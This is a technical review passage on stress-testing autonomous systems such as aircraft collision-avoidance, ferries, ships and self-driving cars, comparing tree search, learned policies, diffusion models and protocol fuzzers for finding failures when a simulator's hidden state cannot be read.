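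The same seed also doesn't guarantee the same disturbances, because its effect depends on the state. Once one system issues an advisory and the other doesn't, the same seed can make a pilot turn in one simulator and fly straight in the other. Some of the difference in outcomes may then come from the pilots' random behaviour rather than from the systems. A tester could check for this by recording the disturbances from the failing run and imposing them on the other system, but the simulator would have to accept disturbances directly.

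### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches in each direction, with 3,000 runs per search, and kept the ten best paths from each. They used a later ACAS X prototype than in the earlier tests.

| System that fails | System that stays safe | Failing paths among 27,000 | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

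In one encounter where only ACAS X failed, the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off. At that speed, an aircraft travels 350 feet during the five-second delay, and levelling off at a quarter of gravitational acceleration takes roughly another 300 feet. The aircraft crossed in altitude before they could respond fully. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which now pushed them back together. With TCAS, no advisory was issued and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X is designed to wait longer before issuing advisories so that it issues fewer unnecessary ones, and this encounter shows a drawback of that choice.

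In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude and crossed vertically three times. TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed, so obeying them reduced the separation. It then reversed the advisories, but the pilots' delay led to two more crossings. ACAS X prevented the collision by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and not changing them.

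Lee and colleagues suspect that part of the explanation is how the systems estimate vertical speed. Neither system can measure another aircraft's vertical speed directly, so both infer it from a series of altitudes rounded to 25 feet. ACAS X uses a more accurate filter to do this. One aircraft changed its vertical speed just before the first advisory, when a lagging estimate would do the most harm. This explanation fits the flight paths, but the estimate is held in a hidden part of the system's memory. A search over seeds can find and reproduce a failure that depends on such an estimate, but engineers still need access to the system to confirm the cause.

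### Do the counts show which system is safer?

Lee and colleagues found 39 failing paths for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X. They considered the difference reassuring because it agrees with earlier studies based on random sampling. The counts alone are weak evidence that TCAS is more vulnerable, because up to ten paths can come from the same search and many of these may be variations of one failure. Even if all 67 paths were independent, two equally vulnerable systems would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in five.

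The starting situations are a better unit to count because each has its own search. If both directions were equally likely to produce a failure, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. This suggests that the search more easily finds situations where only TCAS fails, but it doesn't show that those failures happen more often. The count also doesn't weight situations by their probability, so one common situation could matter more than twenty rare ones.

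Ordinary simulation gives stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS. On the set of almost 6 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was $2.18 \times 10^{-4}$ with TCAS and $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ with ACAS X, a reduction of about 20 per cent. Other sets gave reductions between 17 and 54 per cent. The differential search shows that ACAS X still does worse than TCAS in some encounters, which these averages hide.

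### A trajectory predictor without hidden steps

The tests of the flight-management trajectory predictor provide little evidence about systems with memory, because the predictor receives each flight plan as a whole. Calling it after each waypoint would have been slow, so Moss and colleagues collected the seeds for all the waypoints and called it once, at the end of the run. Until then, the action history records only a partly written flight plan.

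In an earlier study cited by Moss and colleagues, researchers ran a full flight management system with a simulated aircraft and used sensor noise as the disturbance. That design is closer to the ACAS X tests because the system responds to events during the flight.

Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to make the search look for severe failures as well as likely ones. A run that ends in failure scores $100(\ln p - d)$, and a safe run scores $\ln p - d$, where $p$ is the probability of the waypoints and $d$ is the miss distance. The factor of 100 raises a failure's score if $\ln p - d$ is positive but lowers it if $\ln p - d$ is negative, so a tester who copies this reward has to check the sign first.

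Another change may have added to the many failures with two identical waypoints in a row. Halfway through each rollout, the program inserts the best seed found so far instead of a random one. The waypoint model stays the same throughout a flight plan, so using a seed twice produces the same waypoint settings twice.

### A ferry with an open and a closed simulator

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software for the small passenger ferry milliAmpere 2, both with and without access to the simulator's state. The ferry made about 400 public crossings of a canal in Trondheim, Norway, in 2022. The software follows a fixed route, avoids other vessels only by changing speed, and updates its information about them every four seconds.

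In the *gray-box* version, the search could observe the simulator's state and directly chose the other vessels' speeds and headings, as well as the errors in the ferry's estimates of their positions. In the *black-box* version, it supplied seeds and the simulator drew these values. The search acted once per second in both versions. About 9 per cent of the gray-box simulations and 8.1 per cent of the black-box simulations ended in failure.

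These figures suggest that the search found failures almost as well without access to the simulator's internals, and engineers needed less knowledge of the ferry to build the black-box test. But the gray-box search could both see the state and control the disturbances directly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. The percentages also count failing simulations, many of which may be variations of the same collision.

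The first searches mostly found collisions in which another vessel hit the stationary ferry. The likelihood term in the reward had not been enough to rule these out. Vatle and colleagues didn't consider them failures of the collision-avoidance software, so they redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving. This removes the clearest cases, but a collision still counts as a failure if another vessel deliberately rams the ferry while it is moving slowly. They therefore reviewed the failures by hand and selected the most realistic ones for analysis.

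In tests with several vessels, the miss distance could also steer the search towards safer situations, because the simulator returned the ferry's average distance to all of them. Two vessels each 90 metres away would rank as more dangerous than one at 10 metres and another at 190, because the averages are 90 and 100 metres. Using the smallest distance instead would avoid the problem.

### Attacking ships in a co-simulation

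Sitorus and colleagues also tested a ship's collision-avoidance system, but they trained a policy to create dangerous encounters instead of running a new tree search for each one. The policy chooses intermediate waypoints for two other ships sailing near the ship under test. Each of the two can receive up to five waypoints and can change direction by at most 30 degrees at each one. These limits prevent them from turning back or constantly changing course to chase the ship under test.

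The system under test was simple. It responded to a threat by reducing the throttle to half and turning a fixed angle to starboard. It also had a known weakness, because it could respond to only one ship at a time. The experiment therefore shows whether the method can exploit a fault the testers already knew about, as with the three-aircraft deadlock.

Sitorus and colleagues trained three policies on 100 traffic situations and counted how many each could turn into a collision. The first used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The second used PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations. The third used *soft actor-critic*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. They trained each policy five times.

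| Policy | Collisions in 100 situations, first training | Average over five trainings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68 | 66.8 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 58 | 65.2 | 5.0 |
| Soft actor-critic | 54 | 51.8 | 5.4 |

After the first training, the recurrent policy seemed clearly ahead of ordinary PPO. Over five trainings, its lead shrank to 1.6 collisions, less than the variation between trainings of the same policy. Results varied less with memory than without it, but five trainings are too few to show that memory helped the policy find more collisions.

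The collisions are also not statistically the most likely ones. The reward penalises abrupt changes of direction using a bell-shaped curve that Sitorus and colleagues chose, and it gives extra credit for steering towards an interception. It does not model how often real ships follow such routes. A high score therefore means that two ships trying to cause a collision can often do so, not that the risk is high in ordinary traffic.

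Each training run took five to seven days on average on 64 processor cores and involved more than a million simulated voyages. This is over 10,000 voyages per traffic situation, compared with 2,000 runs for each two-aircraft encounter. This much computation can be worthwhile if testers can reuse the policy on new situations or new versions of the system. The scores don't show whether a policy works on new situations, because they come from the same 100 situations that Sitorus and colleagues used for training.

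The recurrent policy's score fell from 68 to 19 when the collision-avoidance system was replaced with one that turned to port instead of starboard. Another 10 million training steps, with the two systems alternating at random, raised the score to 55 on either system. A tester who used the original policy on the new system without retraining it could have mistaken the fall in collisions for an improvement in safety.

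## Can a learned policy work from histories?

A tree search stores each result under the history that produced it, so the result can't guide the search from any other history. The tree that Lee and colleagues built for one aircraft encounter couldn't be used for the next, however similar the two were.

A neural network policy uses the same weights at every step and from every starting state, so an update after one run also changes what it does in others. If the starting state is fixed and the tester controls all the randomness, the policy doesn't need to read the state to cause a failure. The tester could reproduce any failure caused by a policy that does read the state by recording its disturbances and replaying them as a fixed list. Reading the state can only make failures easier to find, or let one policy work from many starting states.

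### A network that reads the state

In their 2018 crosswalk tests, Koren and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian. At each step, the network received each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and set the distribution of the disturbances. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make disturbances that had led to high rewards more likely.

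Giving the network positions and velocities meant the method was no longer black-box, because the simulator had to export them. The inputs also omitted the memory of the tracker that the car used to smooth its measurements, which is part of the state.

| Scenario | Tree search, calls to Step | Network, calls to Step | Tree search, reward | Network, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
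| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane centre | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means that the disturbances were more ordinary. The network did better than the tree search in all three scenarios, even after Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards with the sensor errors set to zero, which gave −71, −15 and −104.

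The advantage in speed is less clear. The paper reports that the network made less than 1 per cent as many calls as the tree search, but in the second scenario it made 43 per cent as many. The tree search's figures are also the average for a single search multiplied by 100, which was meant to give confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, the network needed about 6 times fewer calls in the first scenario and 16 times fewer in the last, but 43 times as many in the second.

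### Replacing the state with a memory

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, the 2019 follow-up, removed the need to read the state. Its solver uses a recurrent network whose memory starts blank at each reset. At every step, the network receives the previous disturbance, updates its memory and outputs a distribution over the next disturbance. The program draws a disturbance from that distribution and passes it to the simulator.

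Each disturbance is drawn at random, so the network's output doesn't determine which one the simulator received. The network must therefore take the previous disturbance as an input, and in this way it receives the whole action history, one entry at a time.

The network needs more than the previous disturbance to choose the next one. If the controller in the gust example failed only after the sequence gust, gust, calm, gust, the network would have to choose another gust after the first gust and a calm step after the second, so it would need its memory to tell the two gusts apart.

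Unlike a tree's label, which is exact, the memory is a learned summary. Training may lead the network to treat "calm, calm" and "gust, calm" alike, which would be useful because both leave the original controller's counter at zero. But the network may also treat two histories alike when they lead to different states, and nothing in the training rules this out. A poor summary makes the search less effective but can't create a false failure, because every failure comes from a run that the simulator has carried out.

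Unlike a search over seeds, the recurrent solver also needs direct control of the disturbances. It learns by shifting its outputs towards values that have worked, which is pointless when the outputs are seeds. It therefore suits a closed system in an environment that accepts disturbances, but not a sealed simulator that accepts only seeds.

A general version of the solver also receives the starting conditions at every step. Each training run begins from randomly chosen starting conditions, so one network can learn to cause collisions from all the possible starts. This requires that the tester can set the starting conditions at each reset.

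### Results over 32 starting regions

The test again used one car and one pedestrian. The starting conditions were the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. Koren and Kochenderfer divided each of the five ranges in half, which gave $2^5 = 32$ regions. They ran the tree search and trained the two simpler networks separately at the centre of each region, but trained the general network only once, over the whole range of starting conditions.

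| Solver | Starts or regions with a collision | Average reward of collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Network that reads the state | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| General recurrent network, at the centres | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| General recurrent network, best of several starts per region | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

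The recurrent network found about as many collisions as the network that reads the state, so in this test the search lost little by not reading the state. The difference of one start in 32 is too small to show that the recurrent network was better.

The count of 32 is not comparable with the others because, for that row, Koren and Kochenderfer sampled starts from across each region and kept the best result. A region could therefore count even if the network failed at its centre, which was the only start the other solvers had. When limited to the centres, the general network found 25 collisions, fewer than the two networks trained separately for each start. But it needed one training run instead of 32, and the disturbances in its collisions were more ordinary. It settled on a solution after about 100 rounds of training, while the separately trained recurrent networks were still improving after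 500.

The average rewards also need careful interpretation, because they cover only the collisions each solver found. The tree search's average leaves out the 11 starts where it found none, and those may have been the hardest.

The reward also only approximates likelihood, so the run with the best reward is not necessarily the most likely failure. At each step, the reward subtracts the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average one, taking all its components together. A run with one step at a distance of 10 and nine at zero scores −10, and so does a run with ten steps at a distance of 1. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the log-density falls by half the square of the distance at each step, which adds up to 50 for the first run and 5 for the second. The first run therefore has a density about $3 \times 10^{19}$ times lower.

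The problem was small, with six disturbance values per step and at most 50 steps, and the car was known to ignore pedestrians until they were in the road. Apart from the tracker, the system under test had little memory for the network to summarise. The result is encouraging for simple systems, but it gives little evidence about whether a learned policy would work for a system with as much memory as ACAS X.

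Even a network with enough memory may not learn to use it. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes controllers that must handle thruster faults they can't observe. In a severe-fault test, four recurrent controllers succeeded 1.9 to 4.0 per cent of the time, no better than a controller without memory (4.8 per cent). A memoryless controller reached 66.4 per cent when the *critic*, a second network that scores the controller's choices during training, was given the hidden faults. A tester with a closed simulator can't give a critic that information. Stress testing may be an easier case, since the recurrent solver receives its own disturbances as input and these determine the hidden state. But the ship tests of Sitorus and colleagues also showed no clear benefit from memory.

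### Go-Explore without a miss distance

The reward used to train the crosswalk networks included the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. Without that term, training favours ordinary disturbances, as the fixed penalty did in the gust example.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, adapted a method that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player earns points only after a long series of correct moves. Go-Explore keeps a pool of entries called *cells*, each holding the history of actions that led to it. One round works as follows:

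1. The program picks a cell at random, favouring cells with high estimated values and few visits.
2. It resets the simulator and replays the cell's history.
3. It continues the run with disturbances drawn uniformly at random.
4. It adds any new cells it reaches. If it reaches an existing cell by a history with a better score or fewer steps, it replaces the stored history.

In the original method, a compressed version of the game's state identifies each cell. To avoid reading the state, Koren and Kochenderfer instead identified cells by the step number and the last disturbance, rounded to a coarse grid. This keeps the pool small, but different hidden states can share a cell.

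In the gust example, "calm, gust" and "gust, gust" would both belong to the cell for a gust at step two. The program would keep "calm, gust", which has a likelihood of 0.09, and discard "gust, gust", which has a likelihood of 0.01 but leaves the drone one gust away from a fall. Replay would still return the simulator to the right state, because each cell stores a complete history, but the search could discard a history that would soon have led to a failure.

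Once Go-Explore has found a failure, a second stage looks for a more likely version of it. The *backward algorithm* trains a policy on the last part of the failing run, then moves the starting point back towards the beginning. Each step is fairly easy because the policy has already learned how to finish the run. The policy can also depart from the original run, which lets it remove disturbances unrelated to the collision.

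Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore against tree search and a recurrent network on three versions of the crosswalk problem. Each solver had 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance included in the reward | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the lane centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Longest run | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
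| Recurrent network | collision | none | none |
| Tree search | collision | collision | none |
| Go-Explore | collision | collision | collision |

Go-Explore was the only solver to find a collision in the hard version. In the other two versions, the collisions it found were less likely than the ones tree search found. It is therefore most useful when no miss distance is available and the runs are long.

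The medium and hard versions both last five seconds, but the hard one has twice as many steps, so each push lasts half as long. Random pushes then cancel out more, and the typical net change in the pedestrian's speed falls by about 30 per cent. Replaying a stored beginning helps because the search doesn't have to find a whole series of useful pushes in one attempt.

The backward algorithm improved every collision the solvers had found. In the easy version, where average disturbances were enough to cause a collision and the best possible reward was zero, it brought the rewards from tree search and the recurrent network close to zero. But it ran for another 100 iterations with a batch size of 5,000, ten times that of the original search, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra simulation.

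### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

A detailed driving simulator can be too slow for the tens of thousands of steps that training requires. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched for a failure in a faster simulator, then used the backward algorithm to transfer it to the detailed one.

The program replayed the disturbances from a failure found in the fast simulator in the slow simulator, where the run might no longer end in a collision. Training began ten steps before the end of this run. The starting point moved four steps earlier whenever a batch contained a failure or the policy reached its training limit without one. After five consecutive moves without a failure, the program rejected the original failure as a product of the fast simulator's inaccuracy.

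Action histories are convenient because disturbances are easier than states to transfer between simulators. A saved state from one simulator generally can't be loaded into another, but a pedestrian's acceleration means the same thing in both. Koren and colleagues repeated each disturbance five times when the simulators' time steps differed. When the sensor models differed, they kept the pedestrian's movements and set the sensor noise to zero.

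| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Costly steps, direct search | Costly steps, backward algorithm | Costly steps, starting from the cheap policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracker in the car | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
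| Simple sensors instead of simulated laser measurements | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The tracker test is the most relevant to hidden memory. The car that took less computation to simulate responded to each measurement on its own, while the other car combined each measurement with earlier ones. A failure found in the car without memory was still a useful starting point for finding failures in the car with memory.

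In the tracker test, starting from the policy learned with fast steps saved 42,050 slow steps but used 112,000 fast ones. The method therefore saved time overall only if a fast step took less than about 38 per cent as long as a slow one.

The step counts also favour the backward algorithm because many of its runs begin near the end. If the simulator can't load a snapshot, it has to replay up to 40 steps before a ten-step run. If the published counts leave out these replayed steps, the true count could be up to about five times as high in a 50-step problem. In the last three tests, the best result would still take fewer steps than direct search, but in the time-step test it might not.

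Koren and colleagues finally tested the method in NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator. After 265,450 steps in a low-fidelity simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a typical direct search would have taken about 110 hours. They didn't run a direct search for comparison, and the car used the simple driving model from the earlier tests.

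Training that started from the policy learned in the faster simulator sometimes found no failure, even where training from scratch found one. Koren and colleagues suspect that the policy's choices had become too uniform for it to explore. A failure that exists only in the slower simulator is a more basic problem, because a search that starts from failures in the faster one may never get near it.

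Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information both ways between a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. Their program returns to the low-fidelity simulator in unfamiliar situations and uses what it learns from the high-fidelity one to correct the low-fidelity one's predictions. On a four-by-four grid, it initially found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search that used only the high-fidelity simulator, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged. Although the paper's title calls the method black-box, the program stores separate estimates for each state, so it has to read the state in both simulators.

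### Models that generate whole runs

Some recent methods generate all the disturbances of a run together instead of choosing them step by step. A *diffusion model* can do this. It learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise gradually. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) began with runs from the ordinary disturbance model and scored each by how close it came to failure. They trained a diffusion model on the runs closest to failure, used it to generate new runs, and repeated the process with a stricter threshold.

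Like the whole-run optimisers, the diffusion model needs control of the disturbances and one score per run, but no access to the state. In a test of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system with 1,200 variables, 69 per cent of its runs ended in failure, and these failures covered 98 per cent of the variety in a reference set of failures from random sampling. Adaptive stress testing with a policy that read the state produced failures in 41 per cent of runs on average, though results varied widely between trainings, and covered 0.2 per cent of the variety. Low coverage is expected from adaptive stress testing because it aims for the single most likely failure, but a tester who wants to know the different ways a system can fail needs broader coverage.

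Delecki and colleagues trained each model for a single starting state. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues added the starting positions and speeds as inputs, much as the general recurrent solver does. The tester has to set these inputs as well as the sensor errors, and needs to know the smallest distance between the vehicles in each run.

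Wang and colleagues trained one model for each direction another car could approach an intersection from. Random sampling produced the rarest type of collision about 1.5 times in a million runs, whereas 21 per cent of the generated runs for that type ended in a collision. For the other three directions, the figure was between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) also uses a separate model for each scenario, so it still shares learning only among similar starts.

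In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the other car's driving style stayed random, so the same sensor errors could cause a collision in one run and not in the next. Replay can't tolerate this randomness, but a diffusion model can because it learns which errors make a collision probable.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion on a commercial truck's driving software. They added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in front. They treated the driving software as a black box, but they needed the distance between the vehicles to score the runs and set the size of the errors. Random sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs.

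| | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions in 300 test runs | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-density of collisions | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The stress-testing policy caused far more collisions than the diffusion model, but through much less likely errors, and its collisions followed similar patterns. The diffusion model's nine collisions were about as likely as ordinary random runs. In four of them the truck could not have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner. The stress-testing policy also worked from nearby starts without further training. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point five metres in either direction, all 200 runs ended in collisions.

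Reusing a policy on a different system is harder. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains a model to generate dangerous starting scenes, using only a danger score from each simulated run and control over the starting scene. The training mainly exposed the weaknesses of one driving policy, and the results did not transfer to driving policies the model hadn't trained against. The ship-testing policy of Sitorus and colleagues had the same limitation. A learned policy can therefore save work across many starting situations, but testers may have to retrain it whenever the system under test changes.

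## What does a partial view of the state add, and when does it mislead?

Action histories are enough to run a search, but they don't show which hidden states are alike or which are close to a failure. Testers usually have some extra information, and the table shows what a search can do with each kind.

| Information | What it adds to histories | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Miss distance | ranks safe runs, so the search can improve before it finds a failure | getting closer may not make a failure more likely |
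| Readable environment around a closed system | lets the search apply results from one situation to similar ones | the system's memory may differ when the situations look the same |
| Outputs or response codes | indicate when the system has done something new | different states can produce the same output |
| Knowledge of the design | shows which inputs could lead towards the goal | the system may not follow its design |

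### When the closest runs are the safest

The AdaStress documentation recommends giving the search a distance to failure that reaches its minimum when a failure occurs. A distance can meet this condition and still guide the search in the wrong direction, because the condition doesn't constrain its values in the runs that lead up to the failure.

Suppose a drone has to fly past a wall, and the tester first chooses the direction of the wind. If the wind blows towards the wall, the drone drifts to within 1 metre, where a proximity sensor always stops it. If the wind blows away from the wall, the drone usually stays 10 metres from it, but in one run out of 100 later disturbances make the controller overcorrect and fly into the wall. Among the runs that don't crash, the closest approaches therefore all happen when the wind blows towards the wall, although the drone never crashes in that wind.

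If we ignore likelihoods, the wind towards the wall returns −1 every time, and the other wind returns −10 until the search finds a collision. With an exploration constant of 10, a tree search of 2,000 runs would try the dangerous wind only about eight times and have an 8 per cent chance of finding a collision. Random sampling would try that wind about 1,000 times and almost certainly find one. Raising the constant to 100 would give the dangerous wind about 300 runs and a 95 per cent chance of a collision, but the miss distance would then guide the search less in problems where it is a good guide.

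Moss and colleagues tested a trajectory predictor using a miss distance that gave the search little guidance. The miss distance was a logarithm of the largest error in turn length, with 10 feet as the limit for a failure. For roughly the first 500 runs, the tree search did about as well as random sampling, so they called the miss distance a noisy measurement of the real distance to a failure.

The size of the errors suggests why. The average miss distance in random runs corresponds to an error of about 0.17 feet. In one published failure, the path overshot by about 3 nautical miles, or 18,000 feet. Errors of a fraction of a foot probably come from ordinary approximations in the calculation, so a run with a slightly larger error isn't necessarily closer to triggering the fault that causes an overshoot of miles. The cross-entropy method also used the miss distance and settled in a local minimum,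 a region where small changes only make the score worse.

A tester can check whether miss distance is useful for finding failures by replaying the beginnings of the closest runs with new random endings. If failures are no more common after these beginnings than after others, miss distance isn't useful. This check works only if failures are common enough to compare.

### Two counters behind one observation

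*Aliasing* occurs when two different hidden states give the same observation. In the gust example, suppose the tester sees only the last disturbance and whether the drone is still flying. If there was a gust at step two, the counter may be at one or two. The table gives the chance of a fall from each state and the average that a search would store if it kept one value for "gust at step two".

| History | Counter | Fall at the next step | Fall by step five |
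|---|---|---|---|
| calm, gust | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| gust, gust | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| average stored under "gust" | – | 0.01 | 0.019 |

In ordinary wind, "calm, gust" is nine times as common as "gust, gust", so the average for the next step is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which is wrong for both states. Over the rest of the run, the stored value is about a fifth of the true danger after "gust, gust", the more promising history.

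The stored value also depends on how the search chooses its disturbances. If the search picks a gust half the time during the first two steps, the two histories become equally common and the average chance of a fall by step five rises from 0.019 to 0.055, even though the drone and the wind model have not changed.

The tester in this example already sees the whole environment, so a readable environment doesn't prevent aliasing.

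### Ways to keep different states apart

The safest remedy is to keep the history as the label and use observations only to decide what to try next. The search would store "calm, gust" and "gust, gust" separately, but it could try both before trying histories that end in calm. A misleading observation may then waste runs, but it can't make the search mix the results of two different states. However, the search still has to learn separately about histories that lead to the same state.

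A search can reduce this duplication by labelling states with a *recent window*, the last few disturbances. Two steps are enough for the drone while it is flying. If the window ends in calm, the counter is at zero; "calm, gust" puts it at one and "gust, gust" at two. This works because a calm step resets the counter. If the controller counted all the gusts since take-off, an early gust could still matter after it had left the window. In the ACAS X tests, a window of five seconds would cover the simulated pilots' delay, but the tracking estimates could depend on older measurements.

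*Predictive state representations*, which Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2001, describe a system's state as a list of forecasts for a chosen set of tests. A *test* here is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its forecast is the probability of those observations if the tester takes those actions. If a partially observable Markov decision process with $n$ hidden states can describe the system, the forecasts for at most $n$ well-chosen tests are enough to calculate the forecast for any other test.

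In the gust example, two questions are enough to separate the flying states if we ignore the five-step limit.

| History | Would one more gust cause a fall? | Would two more gusts cause a fall? | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | 0 |
| gust, calm | no | no | 0 |
| gust | no | yes | 1 |
| gust, gust | yes | yes | 2 |

The tester can fill in the middle columns by resetting the drone, replaying each history and adding the extra gusts. The answers match for the empty history and "gust, calm", so the tester can correctly group them, which a search that labels states by history can't do. But if the tester asks only about one more gust, the empty history and "gust" also look identical, and the aliasing returns. The method depends on choosing the right questions, and each answer requires a replay.

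### How protocol fuzzers guess a server's state

Software testers have the same problem with network servers. *Fuzzing* means sending a program many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A server's response to a message can depend on earlier messages, such as a login request, so a fuzzer has to test sequences of messages.

AFLNet, a fuzzer released in 2020, uses the server's *response codes* as a stand-in for its state. These are the numbers a server sends back to report the result of a request. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *AFLNet Five Years Later*, describe how it works:

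1. The fuzzer chooses a response code, favouring those it has rarely tested and those that have led to new behaviour.
2. It chooses a stored message sequence that produces this code.
3. It keeps the messages needed to reach the code, changes the messages that follow, and sends the rest unchanged.
4. It stores the new sequence if the sequence produces a new code, a new transition between codes or new coverage of the server's program.

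The fuzzer restarts the server between message sequences so that every sequence begins in the same state. Each sequence is therefore an action history, and the first part of step 3 is a replay. With this method, AFLNet found an undocumented shortcut between two states of a video-streaming server and then a critical security flaw.

A tester who infers a system's state from its response codes can mistake different states for the same one. In *StateAFL*, Natella (2021) gives the example of a web server that returns code 200 for both a GET request, which only fetches data, and a POST request, which may change data and so affect what the server does next. *APFuzz* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that file-transfer servers also use code 200 for several kinds of command.

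A wrong merge can hide a failure. Suppose a server crashes on the third POST in a session and answers every earlier request with 200. A fuzzer that compares sequences only by their response codes tries "GET, GET" first and stores it. It later tries "POST, POST", gets the same codes and discards the sequence, which is one message short of the crash. It must then generate all three POSTs in one attempt. A search that labels states by history would keep "POST, POST" and could add a third POST. AFLNet would probably keep it too, because it also records how often the server runs each part of its code, but a tester without access to the program doesn't have that record.

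Codes can also split one state into several. In a small file-transfer server, Natella found that five different codes corresponded to the same memory contents. Over 24 hours, AFLNet inferred 23 states for this server, while Natella's own fuzzer, StateAFL, inferred 11. Splitting wastes time because the fuzzer repeats the same tests from states that only appear to differ, but it doesn't hide a failure the way a wrong merge can.

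### What do inferred states gain?

Meng and colleagues measured how much response codes help a fuzzer on 12 servers, with ten 24-hour runs per setting. When the fuzzer had no access to the servers' code, using response codes clearly increased the amount of code it reached on six servers. On two others, the fuzzer ended up reaching a similar amount of code with or without them, but got there about four and six times faster with them. On the remaining four, response codes made almost no difference, and these servers tended to have few distinct ones.

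The codes helped much less when the fuzzer also had data on which parts of the program had run. The number of transitions between codes rose by an average of 3,567 per cent, but code coverage rose by only 0.01 per cent. Two servers account for nearly all of the increase in transitions, and the average increase on the other ten was about 72 per cent. On OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, the number of transitions rose from 94 to 30,481 while code coverage fell by 1.1 per cent. A fuzzer that keeps sequences because they produce new transitions will collect many transitions, so the count is a poor measure of how well it has tested the server.

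StateAFL reads the state from memory instead. It adds code to the server that records the contents of long-lasting memory after each exchange of messages, then gives similar contents the same label. On 13 servers, Natella found that StateAFL's coverage was comparable to AFLNet's or better, without having to write code for each protocol. StateAFL also crashed one server that the other fuzzers didn't, but Natella attributes this to the extra strain it put on the server's memory, not to better knowledge of the state. Grouping similar contents also risks giving different states the same label, because a counter of one and a counter of two may differ by only a couple of bits.

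Other tools infer the state machine from the server's source code. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol* (2024) uses a language model to do this. AFLNet covered 22 to 32 per cent more statements with the resulting machines than with those from four other methods. But on encrypted protocols, AFLNet didn't have the keys and could test only the messages exchanged before encryption began.

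*Extracting Protocol Format as State Machine via Controlled Static Loop Analysis* (2023) reports 1.2 to 3.3 times the coverage of other tools and twelve previously unknown bugs, two of which the other tools also found. Its state machines describe the format of valid messages, so these gains come from sending messages that the server accepts and aren't evidence that the fuzzer can distinguish the server's hidden states. Both tools need the source code, which a tester with a closed binary doesn't have.

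### Learning the state machine by experiment

*Active automata learning* builds a model of a closed system from its responses alone. The best-known method, Angluin's L\*, fills in a table much like the one for the drone, with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. It treats two histories as leading to the same state if every continuation in the table gives the same result after both. It builds a proposed machine from these groups, then looks for an input sequence to which the machine and the real system respond differently. If it finds one, it adds a continuation that separates the states it had wrongly merged.

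With only the one-gust column, the method would treat counter values of zero and one as the same state. The proposed machine might then predict that the drone survives three gusts from the start. Trying that sequence would reveal the mistake, and adding the two-gust column would correct it. But the correction depends on finding such a sequence, and there are theoretical limits on how sure a tester can be that no errors remain.

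A correct model would merge equivalent histories, and the tester could set its state freely, so even dynamic programming would work on it. For the drone, the tester could calculate the failure probability directly from a four-state machine.

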